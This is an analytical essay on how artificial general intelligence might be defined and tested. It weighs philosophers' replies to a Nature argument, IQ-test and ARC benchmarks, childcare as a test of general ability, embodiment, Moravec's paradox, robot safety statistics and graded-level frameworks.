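In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that generally intelligent machines already exist. Two of the four are philosophers, and the others work in computer science and linguistics. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy blog, quotes the argument at length and drew replies from several other philosophers. The argument goes roughly as follows:

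1. A generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.
2. Humans are generally intelligent. There is no exact threshold, but we can recognise clear cases, and a pocket calculator clearly falls short.
3. We judge other people's intelligence from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. We should judge machines in the same way.
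4. Judged in this way, current language models perform comparably to human experts. We credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.
5. The usual objections, such as the lack of a body or of independent goals, point to things that intelligence doesn't require.

Tim Maudlin disputed the third premise. A machine that looked up its answers in an enormous table listing a good reply to every possible typed message would behave perfectly and understand nothing. When we infer intelligence from a person's behaviour, Maudlin argued, we also know that the person has a human brain and isn't cheating with a phone. He compared this to buying fruit, where a quick look is normally enough, but not once you know that people have been making convincing fakes.

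This shows that intelligence can't consist only of producing the right behaviour. It is a weaker objection to using behaviour as evidence of intelligence, because nobody could build the table, which would be larger than the visible universe. Maudlin replied that language models prove an unintelligent system producing the same behaviour can be much smaller. But this assumes the point in dispute, that language models are unintelligent.

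Daniel Story found an inconsistency between the first premise and the fifth. The four authors define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss the demand for a body as "an anthropocentric bias". If human abilities set the standard, that standard may well include controlling one's own movements. An alien that talked to us by radio might then be very intelligent without being generally intelligent in their sense. Story seems right, though the authors could repair the argument by explicitly excluding motor control from cognitive tasks and giving a reason.

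Will Conner thought the paper dealt too quickly with independent goals. It compares language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could give accurate answers without ever starting a conversation. Conner suggested that general intelligence might instead require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them flexibly, and that language models might be incapable of this even in principle. The ARC-AGI-3 results have since weakened the second suggestion. Players must work out the goal for themselves, and Astra did, although someone still had to start the game. The first suggestion has some force in childcare, because a babysitter must act without being asked, such as when a toddler heads for the stairs.

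The paper also answers the complaint that children learn from far fewer examples than language models do. It argues that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. Elisa Freschi replied that the gap is so large that models must be learning in a quite different way. Chollet's followers would object to the chess example because, on their definition, the faster learner is the more intelligent of the two, however well both end up playing.

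Kenny Easwaran questioned the second premise. The assumption that humans have general intelligence is presented as following Alan Turing. Turing had an exact idea of a universal computer, but Easwaran wasn't convinced that Turing would have applied it to intelligence.

The argument makes a good case that a system needn't have a body or start its own projects to be intelligent. Its weak point is the phrase "almost all" in the first premise. Remembering what happened yesterday and learning from it are cognitive tasks, and GPT-5 could do neither a few months before the argument appeared. One commenter, David Duffy, compared such gaps to Korsakoff's syndrome, which leaves people unable to form new memories, and thought that someone with these deficits could still be generally intelligent. That seems true, and it is a problem for anyone who insists on 100 per cent. But nobody would leave such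 a person in charge of a small child for a week, so showing that a system is generally intelligent doesn't establish that it could do that work.

### The case for testing abilities directly

The best argument for cognitive tests is that other people can repeat them. Ball and Cotra could disagree about whether Claude Opus 4.5 did "most economically valuable work" because there was no procedure for settling the question. Anyone with access to the same model, games and software can check an ARC score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high once it could retain its reasoning and compress its history. A score therefore measures the model and its software together, and a report that names only the model is incomplete. The Hendrycks battery is harder to repeat exactly because it specifies tasks but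 no fixed set of questions, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may arrive at different totals.

Tests also measure ability separately from market conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues do not equate AGI with economic value, because the iPhone has earned billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. They also say that their score doesn't directly predict automation.

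The third advantage is that cognitive tests can help show why an AI fails. If an AI loses money running a vending machine, the cause could be bad arithmetic, gullibility or forgetting what it ordered last week. Cotra suspected that the problem was learning on the job and long-term memory. A list of failed jobs could not have confirmed this, but a test profile with a score of zero for long-term memory storage comes much closer. Developers then know what to work on, and parents know not to rely on the AI to remember an allergy.

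Most of these researchers leave out motor skill on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind, not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". Chen and his co-authors point to Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. The exclusion isn't total, since the Hendrycks battery includes a question about which way a zip should move to close a suitcase and awards a point for quick and accurate use of a mouse pointer. It could therefore test whether a machine knows how to lift a child out of the bath, but not whether it can do it. People who would judge a machine by an everyday job don't accept that this omission is minor.

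### A 960-line program with a near-average IQ

A person's score on an intelligence test is assumed to reflect general intelligence, but this assumption may fail for machines. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a Perl program of about 960 lines that scored between 59 and 112.5 on 12 IQ tests. Its average score was 96.27, compared with about 100 for people.

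The program recognised a few standard kinds of question. It searched the text for keywords such as "next" and "sequence", then checked whether the numbers followed a familiar pattern, such as adding or multiplying by the same amount each time. For questions about missing parts of words, it searched a word list for a match. Sanghi and Dowe listed nine common types of question, and the program had no code for six of them, including picture puzzles and comparisons. For questions it couldn't process, they gave it the average score from random guessing, which was a quarter of a mark when there were four options. They also rewrote most of the questions by hand in a form the program could read.

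All that help makes the result less impressive as programming, but just as much of a problem for IQ tests. Eight years later a psychologist, Detterman, issued a challenge for a computer to earn a real IQ score on a specially designed battery, and doubted that anyone would try soon. Dowe and Hernandez Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that the 2003 program was already such an attempt. That isn't quite fair to Detterman, because he proposed a *new* battery, and Sanghi and Dowe themselves wrote that the program would fail a test with unfamiliar types of question.

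The underlying problem is that a short test can measure a person's general ability only because human abilities go together. In the simplest model, a person's score on test $i$ is

$$x_i = \lambda_i\, g + e_i$$

where $g$ is general ability, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the test depends on it, and $e_i$ is everything particular to that test. If scores are standardised, two tests correlate at $\lambda_i \lambda_j$. With both values at 0.7 the correlation is 0.49, so people who are two standard deviations above average at number sequences will typically be about one above average at vocabulary. A psychologist can therefore learn something about abilities that she hasn't tested. The Perl program could continue number sequences because someone had written code for continuing number sequences. Nothing followed about anything else.

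This objection defeats any attempt to infer a machine's general ability from an ordinary IQ score. It has less force against the Hendrycks battery, which tests ten abilities separately and doesn't infer one from another. The Perl program would score close to zero on that battery. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite some evidence that abilities go together in AI systems. Ilić and Gignac found that many capabilities rise together with the amount of computing used in training. But the pattern differs from the one in people, because an AI system can get full marks in mathematics and be unable to remember the previous day, and hardly any person is like that.

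The newer tests still rely on correlation *within* each ability, since a few tasks have to stand for all the others of that kind. Chollet addresses this by keeping the tasks new and hidden. That would have stopped the Perl program, but people can still design systems around the format. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The previous year's winner had scored 24 per cent, though on a different set of tasks. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 87.22 with a much larger open model and attributes the score to many separate design and training choices. Such results probably reflect some of the designers' own intelligence.

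Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, puts the difficulty in a general form. He writes the generality of a system $A$ as its average performance $\Pi$ over tasks $\tau$ drawn from some distribution $\mu$:

$$\mathcal{G}_\mu(A) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\left[\Pi(\tau, A)\right]$$

He argues that the claim that something is AGI is undefined without a stated $\mu$, and GPT-5's profile shows how much the choice of $\mu$ can matter. With equal weights, GPT-5 scores 57 per cent. It would score 97 per cent on a battery of only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but 30 per cent on one of only working memory, the two kinds of long-term memory, and vision. The second battery seems closer to what looking after a two-year-old requires.

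Majumdar also proves that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer count as AGI. If a small change means swapping a few tasks for others, this affects only systems very close to the threshold, since replacing one task in a hundred can lower an average by at most one percentage point. Slightly rewording every task is also a small change, but it could lower the average far more. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions to catch models that have trained on the originals.

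Good results on tests of memory and reasoning would be reassuring about a human babysitter's other abilities, because people who can remember and reason well can nearly always tell when a child has gone suspiciously quiet. A machine's ability to notice this would have to be tested separately.

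## The view that one ordinary job, such as childcare, is the best test

Some people think that a single ordinary job, such as childcare, could settle whether a machine has general intelligence. Putting a machine in charge of a child is the most direct way to find out whether it would notice that the child has gone quiet. No standard paper argues for childcare as the deciding test. The view appears in columns, blog posts and forum threads, often as little more than the remark that AI will deserve the name once it can babysit, so anyone who wants the full argument has to piece it together.

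People have long used everyday tasks as goals for AI. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1970 that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Wozniak's coffee test also uses an everyday task. Childcare is a harder test than making coffee because a toddler moves around and objects to things, and a mistake can hurt the child.

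### Frey, Brooks and the Tong test

The futurist Thomas Frey proposes a "Diaper Test" for humanoid robots. His column *The Turing Test for Humanoid Robots* describes an exhausted mother changing her two-month-old son at two in the morning while he kicks and the mess spreads. A robot passes if it could take over from her. It would have to hold a fragile body without pressing too hard, clean up, adjust to sudden movements and calm the baby. In *The Wrong Problem*, Frey adds that the mother must trust the robot enough to leave the room. He contrasts this with the figures robot makers prefer to publish, such as payload and battery life, and thinks no robot is close to passing. Frey wants to know whether robots belong in homes, and he doesn't claim that a robot that passed would be generally intelligent.

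In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposes two jobs as tests of general intelligence. He wanted to replace the Turing test because stupid chatbots had done well at it. One job is eldercare, in which a robot helps an ageing man go on living at home for ten or twenty years. The robot must know that a used tissue on the floor needs different treatment from a sock. When the man starts losing words, it must work out what "the red thing over there" refers to. It must judge when pushing him to do something himself is good for him. If it notices that his pyjamas are wet and he asks it not to tell his children, it must decide whether to keep quiet.

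Brooks's other candidate is a planner, which needs no body and must design a hospital's dialysis ward as if nobody had ever designed one. It has to realise without being told that waiting relatives will get bored and that some patients will arrive late through no fault of their own. One reader objected that people rarely do such things well the first time, so a planner that did would be superintelligent. Brooks set no pass mark for either job. He compared them to a PhD, which nobody earns through a single multiple-choice exam, and expected evaluators to keep challenging the machines for years.

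The closest academic proposal to this view is the Tong test, named after the Chinese character for "general". In *The Tong Test*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) argue that no list of tasks can establish generality, because if *N* tasks are too few, so are *N* + 1. They propose generating endless tasks in simulated homes and observing what a machine does without instructions, such as whether it ignores a crying baby because nobody trained it for that, or gives sharp scissors to a small child who asks for them. In one proposed scene, a cup stands at the edge of a table, and the tester watches whether the machine moves it.

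The *N* + 1 argument proves too much, since the same reasoning would show that no number of grains makes a heap. Peng and colleagues also accept that real testers will have to settle for a finite sample. Still, anyone who would test a machine on one job has to explain how one job could be enough if a hundred tasks are too few. The best answer is that a job like childcare keeps producing tasks that nobody listed in advance.

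Members of the same group later tested 17 models on eight household tasks in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Each model controlled a virtual person in a simulated home. For most tasks, the software gave the model three camera views and a written list of the objects in the scene with their positions. The model replied with commands such as "move to this object and pick it up", so it never had to work out how to close the virtual person's fingers.

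| Task | Best score out of 100 | Best model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting gifts | 69.06 | GPT-5 | 69.06 |
| Counting objects | 54.00 | o3 | 36.00 |
| Setting tables | 28.68 | GPT-5 | 28.68 |
| Tidying up rooms | 23.22 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.00 |
| Building blocks | 12.50 | Doubao 1.5 Vision Pro | 3.75 |
| Packing a suitcase | 12.38 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.50 |
| Jigsaw puzzle | 8.00 | Grok 3 | 6.03 |
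| Finding out what buttons do | 5.00 | Doubao 1.5 Vision Pro | 3.33 |
| Mean of all eight | 24.53 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.54 |

The models did best when they only had to look around and answer, and worst when they had to act on things and watch what happened. Toddlers do this kind of experiment for fun, such as pressing a button to see which light comes on.

These scores are a poor guide to the present, though. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the jump on ARC-AGI-3 between May and September 2026 shows how quickly scores can change. Zhang and colleagues also gave the models no memory system, and they tested no people, assuming that people can do the tasks. On another set of tasks in simulated rooms, people scored 74.74 and o3 scored 67.70, according to *General Testing*, the site of BIGAI, the Beijing institute behind the test. A score of 24 out of 100 is therefore hard to interpret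 without knowing what a person would get.

BIGAI's scale is also a poor match for babysitting, because it ties its levels to stages of child development, such as ages three to four and five to six. A machine at the top of that scale would be about as competent as a six-year-old, who is too young to look after a toddler.

### An afternoon with a two-year-old

Official descriptions of childcare are less sentimental. O*NET OnLine, the US government's database of occupations, lists 24 tasks for childcare workers, from changing nappies and sanitising toys to keeping records and taking attendance. A companion list of related duties adds removing hazards, taking a child's temperature and going with the child to the doctor. Some of these tasks apply only to nurseries. The rest, for one afternoon in a private home, can be grouped into about six demands.

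| Demand | Official wording, shortened | With a two-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Maintain a safe play environment | Seeing the coin under the sofa before the child does |
| Safe handling | Dress children and change diapers | Getting the arm of a rigid, furious child into a sleeve |
| Interpreting the child | Observe behaviour for irregularities | Telling an earache from rage about the wrong cup |
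| Constant attention | Shift between sources of information | Draining pasta while listening to the next room |
| Improvising | Organise recreational activities | Rain, and the favourite toy has broken |
| Judging when to call for help | Respond to emergencies | A bump on the head, and now the child wants to sleep |

These demands arrive together. If the child falls while the pasta is boiling, the carer has to decide within a second or two which matters more. A machine could pass a separate test for each row and still fail when they are combined. Most of the afternoon is uneventful, but one minute of inattention in four hours could lead to disaster, even with an otherwise excellent carer.

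The database lists 16 abilities that matter for the job, including near and far vision, understanding speech, selective attention and "problem sensitivity", which means recognising that something is wrong or is about to go wrong. None concerns hands, strength or balance, although changing a nappy is work for the hands. This is probably because employers can take those physical abilities for granted in any applicant, which they couldn't do with a robot.

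### The argument, premise by premise

At its strongest, the case for childcare as a test goes like this:

1. Almost any adult can look after a two-year-old for an afternoon.
2. Doing it takes many different abilities at once.
3. No narrow shortcut would let a machine do it without those abilities.
4. So a machine that can do it is generally intelligent.

The first premise keeps the standard fair, and employment data support it. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Childcare Workers*, the job requires no previous experience and only short on-the-job training, and American states set no educational requirements for nannies. Licensed nurseries are stricter, and staff often have to pass a background check. But the short training understates what a carer has learned, because even a 16-year-old babysitter has spent 16 years living in homes, including as a small child.

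The second premise is true of people. Whether it is true of machines depends on the third premise, because a machine might meet the same demands in a different way.

A robot might get thousands of toddlers safely through the afternoon without having any general intelligence. For example, a company could build a robot only for childcare and run it in the company's own padded playroom. The robot would have soft arms for lifting, sensors in the child's clothes would report temperature and position, and the room would contain nothing small enough to swallow. A person in a control centre would take over whenever the child did something unusual.

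Stricter conditions would exclude a machine that relies on a padded room or a control centre. Suppose the machine has to work in a home it has never seen, with a child it has never met, after ten minutes of instructions from a parent and with no human backup. The third premise then looks much more plausible, though how much more depends on how long and varied the job is. Frey's test is the easiest to pass by a shortcut, because changing one nappy is a short physical routine that a cradle with arms might manage. Twenty years with Brooks's Rodney would be the hardest, because his needs change and his baby grandchild may grow up and become a doctor in that time.

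A chimpanzee mother keeps her infant alive for years, with gentle hands and constant attention, in surroundings more dangerous than a living room. If that were enough for human-like general intelligence, chimpanzees would have it. Unlike the chimpanzee, a babysitter understands a note about a nut allergy and tells the parents afterwards what happened. She may also have to do something she has only heard about, since *Nannies*, an archived government profile, lists first aid and resuscitation among the duties. Current language models are best at these additional parts of the job, while robots fail at the parts that chimpanzees can do.

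So childcare seems to test two sets of abilities, and a machine that managed both in an unfamiliar house would have a wider range of abilities than any existing system. It could still be very bad at planning a dialysis ward, so passing would be strong evidence of general intelligence but not proof.

### Passing and failing

A person can fail the childcare test and still have general intelligence. A mathematician who is paralysed from the neck down, for example, cannot dress a child or catch one who is falling. Anyone who proposes minding a toddler alone as a requirement for general intelligence has to change the test so that she can pass.

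The same asymmetry came up when a father on the forum LessWrong tried some popular tests for AI on his children. In *I ran the standard AI litmus tests on my two toddlers*, he reports that his two-year-old daughter spoke in sentences nobody could follow and would have failed the Turing test. A commenter replied that the test only works on those who can communicate. The father conceded that his daughter's failure didn't invalidate the test, but pointed out that he could dismiss the failure only because he already knew she had a mind, which nobody knows in advance about a machine.

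Invented numbers show how lopsided the evidence can be. Suppose that 20 per cent of generally intelligent systems would pass the childcare test, because most of them have no suitable body, and that 1 per cent of other systems would pass by some shortcut. Evidence changes the odds that a system is generally intelligent by the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{general})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{not general})}$$

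A pass multiplies the odds that a system is general by 0.20/0.01 = 20. A failure multiplies them by 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81, which lowers them only slightly. If nanny robots in padded rooms were common and 10 per cent of narrow systems could pass, a pass would only double the odds.

Now suppose that every system gets a suitable body and time to practise with it, so that 90 per cent of the generally intelligent ones would pass. If 1 per cent of the others again pass by using shortcuts, a failure multiplies the odds that a system is generally intelligent by 0.10/0.99, or about 0.1. A test that controls for the body is therefore far more informative than one that doesn't.

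### Lending the machine a body

The machine could direct a human carer through an earpiece and a camera, telling her, for example, that the child has been quiet for two minutes and that somebody should go and look. The paralysed mathematician could do this too. But a competent carer would have gone to look anyway, so good care would show little about the machine. No parent should agree to a carer who only follows the machine's instructions, although that would make the machine's ability easier to judge.

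A product already on the market happens to offer a better option. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), a Russian article, describes NEO, a humanoid robot made by the company 1X that sells for about $20,000. The "awkward catch" in the article's title is that a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controls the robot. This would allow a fair comparison, because a person and an AI system could each try to do the job with the same robot. If the person succeeded and the AI failed, the robot's hands would not explain the failure.

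In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that people need very little training to do useful work by remotely controlling existing robots, so robotics mainly lacks a learner as good as a human. This seems right for picking up dishes, but nobody has shown that it is right for looking after toddlers, where a half-second delay or a weak sense of touch could matter a great deal. If a human operator couldn't safely dress a child through NEO either, we couldn't infer anything about an AI's mind from its failure to do so.

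Such a comparison makes it easier to judge the system that proves theorems but can't dress a child. Today it fails partly because it has no arms. If it were given arms and plenty of practice and still failed where ordinary people succeeded, it would lack something that nearly every adult has. Under a definition based on human breadth, it wouldn't be general yet, even though it can prove theorems.

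### Whether a body belongs in the definition

Peng and colleagues include embodiment among the five features of AGI, along with the ability to handle endless tasks, starting tasks on its own, human-compatible values and an understanding of causes. They do so mainly because they see the purpose of AGI as serving society, which requires it to take part in human life and production. This is a reason to want robots, but it does little to explain what intelligence is, and they weaken the requirement by accepting a virtual body.

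They also have an empirical reason. In studies that gave language models and children the same psychological experiments, the models did badly at understanding objects, actions and causes, and Peng and colleagues suggest that such knowledge may require exploring the world with a body. Some researchers go further and hold that general intelligence can't emerge without a body. Even if that is true, it concerns how a mind acquires an ability. A sailor who loses both arms still knows how knots work. A system could learn about falling cups in simulation, or from the records of a million robots, and then run on a computer without a body.

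Hendrycks and colleagues, whose definition covers only the mind, seem to have the better argument about whether AGI needs limbs. Brooks's planner supports their view, since it has no body and he offers it as a full example of AGI. But a definition should still include judgement about the physical world, such as how hard to hold a wriggling child or how long a child takes to reach the stairs. A written exam will test only part of this judgement, because much of it consists of reacting in time. A good test may therefore need to supply a body, even though the definition can leave it out.

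### Moravec's paradox

The contrast between proving theorems and looking after toddlers is an example of Moravec's paradox. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He argued that natural selection has made animals superb at seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought is so recent that people are still bad at it.

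If Moravec was right, childcare is a good test because it seems easy. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives the most careful defence of this idea. The human brain has around 100 trillion connections, and storing a setting for each would take about 100 terabytes, far more than the 400 or so megabytes the genome holds. Evolution therefore can't have written the settings into our genes, but it could improve how the brain learns them. Erdil estimates that a brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations by the age of 30. Leading AI systems already use at least as many in training, and far more data. If their learning methods were as good as the brain's, they would be superhuman at everything. They aren't, so the brain must have better methods for some tasks. Erdil expects these to be ancient tasks that mattered for survival.

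Erdil also explains why people misjudge difficulty. We call a task hard when the best people are much better at it than the rest. Mathematicians can differ tenfold in productivity, but hardly anyone is ten times better than others at walking across a room, because natural selection has brought almost everyone close to the same high level. He concluded in December 2024 that research mathematics and software engineering would be automated before plumbing and surgery. Events in 2026 have supported his prediction about mathematics. By the same reasoning, childcare should be automated late, since ordinary adults differ so little in how reliably they keep a child safe for an afternoon.

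Small differences between people at a task can mean that evolution has perfected the skill, but they can also mean that the task has a low ceiling. People differ very little at switching on a lamp, for example, and a machine costing a few pounds can do that. Another objection, from a comment on Erdil's essay, is that walking and talking seem easy only because nobody remembers learning them.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects Moravec's paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he points out that nobody has ever tested it. A test would need to take a fair sample of tasks and plot each one's difficulty for people against its difficulty for machines. Researchers overlook the thousands of tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, and those that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. They remember the tasks that are easy for one and hard for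 the other, because those are interesting to work on, and a sample made up only of such tasks will always look like a paradox.

He doubts the evolutionary story too, because reasoning may depend on the older abilities rather than form a separate layer on top of them. He also thinks the paradox gives people false comfort about robots. Computer vision was a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines until deep learning transformed it around 2012.

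Narayanan's point about selection is convincing, and it means that nobody should cite the paradox as a law that keeps childcare safe from automation. Machines are still better at proving theorems than at looking after toddlers, but another of his suggestions explains this well. He suggests that machines improve fastest where they can check millions of attempts automatically, as in chess, and slowly where they can't, as in legal argument. He took this as a reason to doubt that AI would soon match human experts in open-ended fields such as science. Mathematics has since turned out to be like chess, because a computer can check every step of a proof in Lean. In childcare, no computer can check whether a two-year-old has had a good afternoon, and nobody can run millions of trials quickly.

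On this account, childcare is hard for machines because data about it are scarce, and enough data might make it easier. Childcare would then be in the position computer vision was in before 2012.

### Household robots in late 2026

Recent results with household robots fit that account. According to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026), the company Figure reported in September 2026 that its humanoids had completed 56 per cent of trials in 30 homes that were new to them. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and only a finished task counted. A version of the model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9 per cent, so that dataset accounted for most of the success.

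This is real progress on the unfamiliar-home condition, the one that excludes padded playrooms, but it is still far from an afternoon's work. If each task succeeds 56 per cent of the time and failures are independent, a robot will complete five tasks in a row about 5.5 per cent of the time. Children are also harder to handle than towels because they move.

Robot hands are also improving. In *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (2026) describes NEO's hands as driven by artificial tendons, able to sense touch and control their force, and water-resistant, which would help when bathing a child. The robot still can't do everyday chores reliably on its own, which is why it needs the person in the headset. None of these results involves handling a child. As of late 2026, no published trial comes close to Frey's test, and an afternoon alone with a toddler would be harder still.

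### Ability and trust

Frey defines passing by what a parent would trust the robot to do. This is a poor measure of the robot's ability, because parents might refuse a safe robot if they prefer human carers, or trust a bad one if it has a kind voice. A mother who hasn't slept for three days would be an especially poor judge. Frey partly recognises this, since elsewhere in the same column he wants paediatric nurses, hospice workers and foster carers to set the standard and decide when a robot has met it.

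Peng and colleagues distinguish trust that a machine can do what it is trying to do from trust that it is trying to do the right thing. A robot that never drops anything but fetches scissors when a child asks for them would earn the first kind of trust but not the second.

Parents trust a teenage babysitter on almost no direct evidence, perhaps after meeting her only twice. Because she is a person, they can assume that she will pull a child back from a road, even if they have never seen her do it. A new machine needs its own track record, and that record has to be very long to cover rare disasters.

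### Three million hours

Suppose a robot causes serious harm at an average rate of $\lambda$ times per hour, and that each hour is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through $n$ hours without any serious harm is

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below some limit, testers need to observe the robot for long enough that a robot at the limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of going that long without an event. Setting $e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05$ gives $\lambda n = \ln 20 \approx 3$. Under what statisticians call the rule of three, the rate is probably below $3/n$ after $n$ hours without an event.

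Showing that robots cause no more than one serious harm per million hours of childcare therefore takes about three million hours without one. A single robot working day and night would need 342 years, while a thousand robots working eight hours a day would need just over a year. The limit is not especially strict. For a child who spends 2,000 hours a year in care, it allows a 1 in 500 chance of serious harm each year, which many parents would find alarming.

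In practice the test is even harder to complete. A robot exactly at the limit would fail it 95 per cent of the time, and even one ten times safer would have about a one in four chance of causing some serious harm during it. After one such harm, testers would need about 4.7 million hours in total to reach the same confidence. The calculation also assumes that the robot doesn't change, so after every major software update testers would have to decide how much of the old record still counts. Hours when the child is asleep also add little evidence of safety.

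Human supervision would make the trials less frightening. A parent could stay in the next room, or an operator could stand ready to take over. Testers could then count how often someone had to step in. Interventions would be far more frequent than injuries, so they would reveal a bad robot quickly. Testers would still have to guess how many interventions had prevented harm, which would become harder as the robot improved.

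Driverless cars show that a machine can build up such a record. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. At an average of 15 to 20 miles an hour, that is about 13 to 18 million hours, several times the number needed under the rule of three for confidence in a rate below one in a million hours. Waymo didn't need a crash-free record because it could compare its crash rate with a known human one, but nobody keeps comparable hour-by-hour figures for babysitters. The record also took time to build. Narayanan notes that Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago.

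Waymo's cars earned this record without being generally intelligent. They can't make a sandwich or understand a note from a parent, and the company made the problem easier by limiting where they drive. A nanny robot with three million safe hours might be just as narrow. Its record would be an excellent reason to hire it, but the number of safe hours wouldn't show how it would cope in a house unlike those in the trials.

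Waymo itself has had this kind of trouble. According to the same Fortune article, several Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway in the autumn of 2026, and one tried to get around the highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. California responded by barring the cars from freeways. A parent could not similarly confine a two-year-old to situations that a robot has mastered.

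## The view that no single threshold is needed

Some researchers think that nobody needs a single line between general and non-general AI, and that most decisions about AI can be made without one. When California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, for example, it had to know how the cars behaved around road works, but it didn't have to decide whether they were intelligent. These researchers would grade systems by degree, or watch for particular events whose consequences are easier to state.

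Parents already judge children's readiness one task at a time. They ask whether a daughter can cross the road alone, stay at home for an hour or mind her little brother, and seldom whether she is mature. She will probably become ready for those tasks years apart.

### A destination that is clear from far away

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares aiming for AGI to driving to the Bay Area. A driver leaving New York can choose a route knowing only the name of the region, but once she reaches San Jose, she needs an address.

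In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord similarly compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain, with superintelligence as the clear air above it. Hikers can see the cloud from the ground, but as they climb, the haze thickens so gradually that they can't say when they entered it. The word "cloud" was still useful when they planned the climb, because they knew to bring a rope for the stretch with poor visibility. In early 2026, Ord thought people could already reasonably disagree about whether AI was inside the cloud.

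The more precise a forecast needs to be, the more this vagueness matters. Ord's forecast is for "transformative" AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median year is 2038, and his 80 per cent range runs from three years away to a hundred. With a range that wide, a one-year disagreement about when AI becomes transformative hardly matters, but it would matter a lot to a company that had to decide this month whether it had reached the threshold.

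Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, also calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud", but she means a collection of many different definitions. Machines might have met all these definitions at about the same time if they had progressed smoothly from mouse to chimpanzee to human, but their progress has been very uneven. Between April 2025 and February 2026, serious people announced three times that AGI had arrived, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

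Toner's problem seems worse than Ord's. People can settle a vague boundary by convention, as the law does when it makes someone an adult on her 18th birthday. But if one person uses "AGI" to mean a machine that can prove theorems, another uses it to mean one that can mind a toddler, and the two machines arrive 15 years apart, a more precise boundary for either meaning would not reconcile them.

AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay from a newsletter critical of AI hype, rejects the idea that any level of capability has special significance. It contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, which had unmistakably worked and changed world politics at once. A company that declares AGI gives businesses and governments nothing comparable to act on, because the effects depend on years of adoption. The essay allows that AI might speed up its own development and cause sudden changes. It calls for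 early warning of this, but argues that definitions of AGI wouldn't detect it. That is a good reason to watch for a different threshold rather than to give up on thresholds.

### Levels of performance and degrees of generality

The best-known alternative to a single threshold is a grid. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) models it on the numbered levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. The rows are levels of performance, and the columns separate narrow systems from general ones.

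| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | People doing online piecework |
| 1: Emerging | An unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
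| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | None |

From Level 2 upwards, machines are compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so their written English is judged only against that of fluent, literate people. A general system's rating is the highest level it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks. It doesn't need a body, though physical skills would make it more general. Like a babysitter, it does need to be able to learn new skills and recognize when to ask for help.

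The grid makes some disputes less confusing. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI. Morris and colleagues place that claim at Level 1 and the definition in OpenAI's charter at Level 4. So two people could agree completely about what a system can do and disagree only about which level counts as AGI.

In practice people still choose one level as the threshold for AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reserves "AGI" for Level 2, which it describes as median human performance on most cognitive tasks. This changes the standard, because Morris and colleagues compare a machine with the median *skilled* adult. For example, the median Finnish translator translates Finnish well, but the median person can't do it at all.

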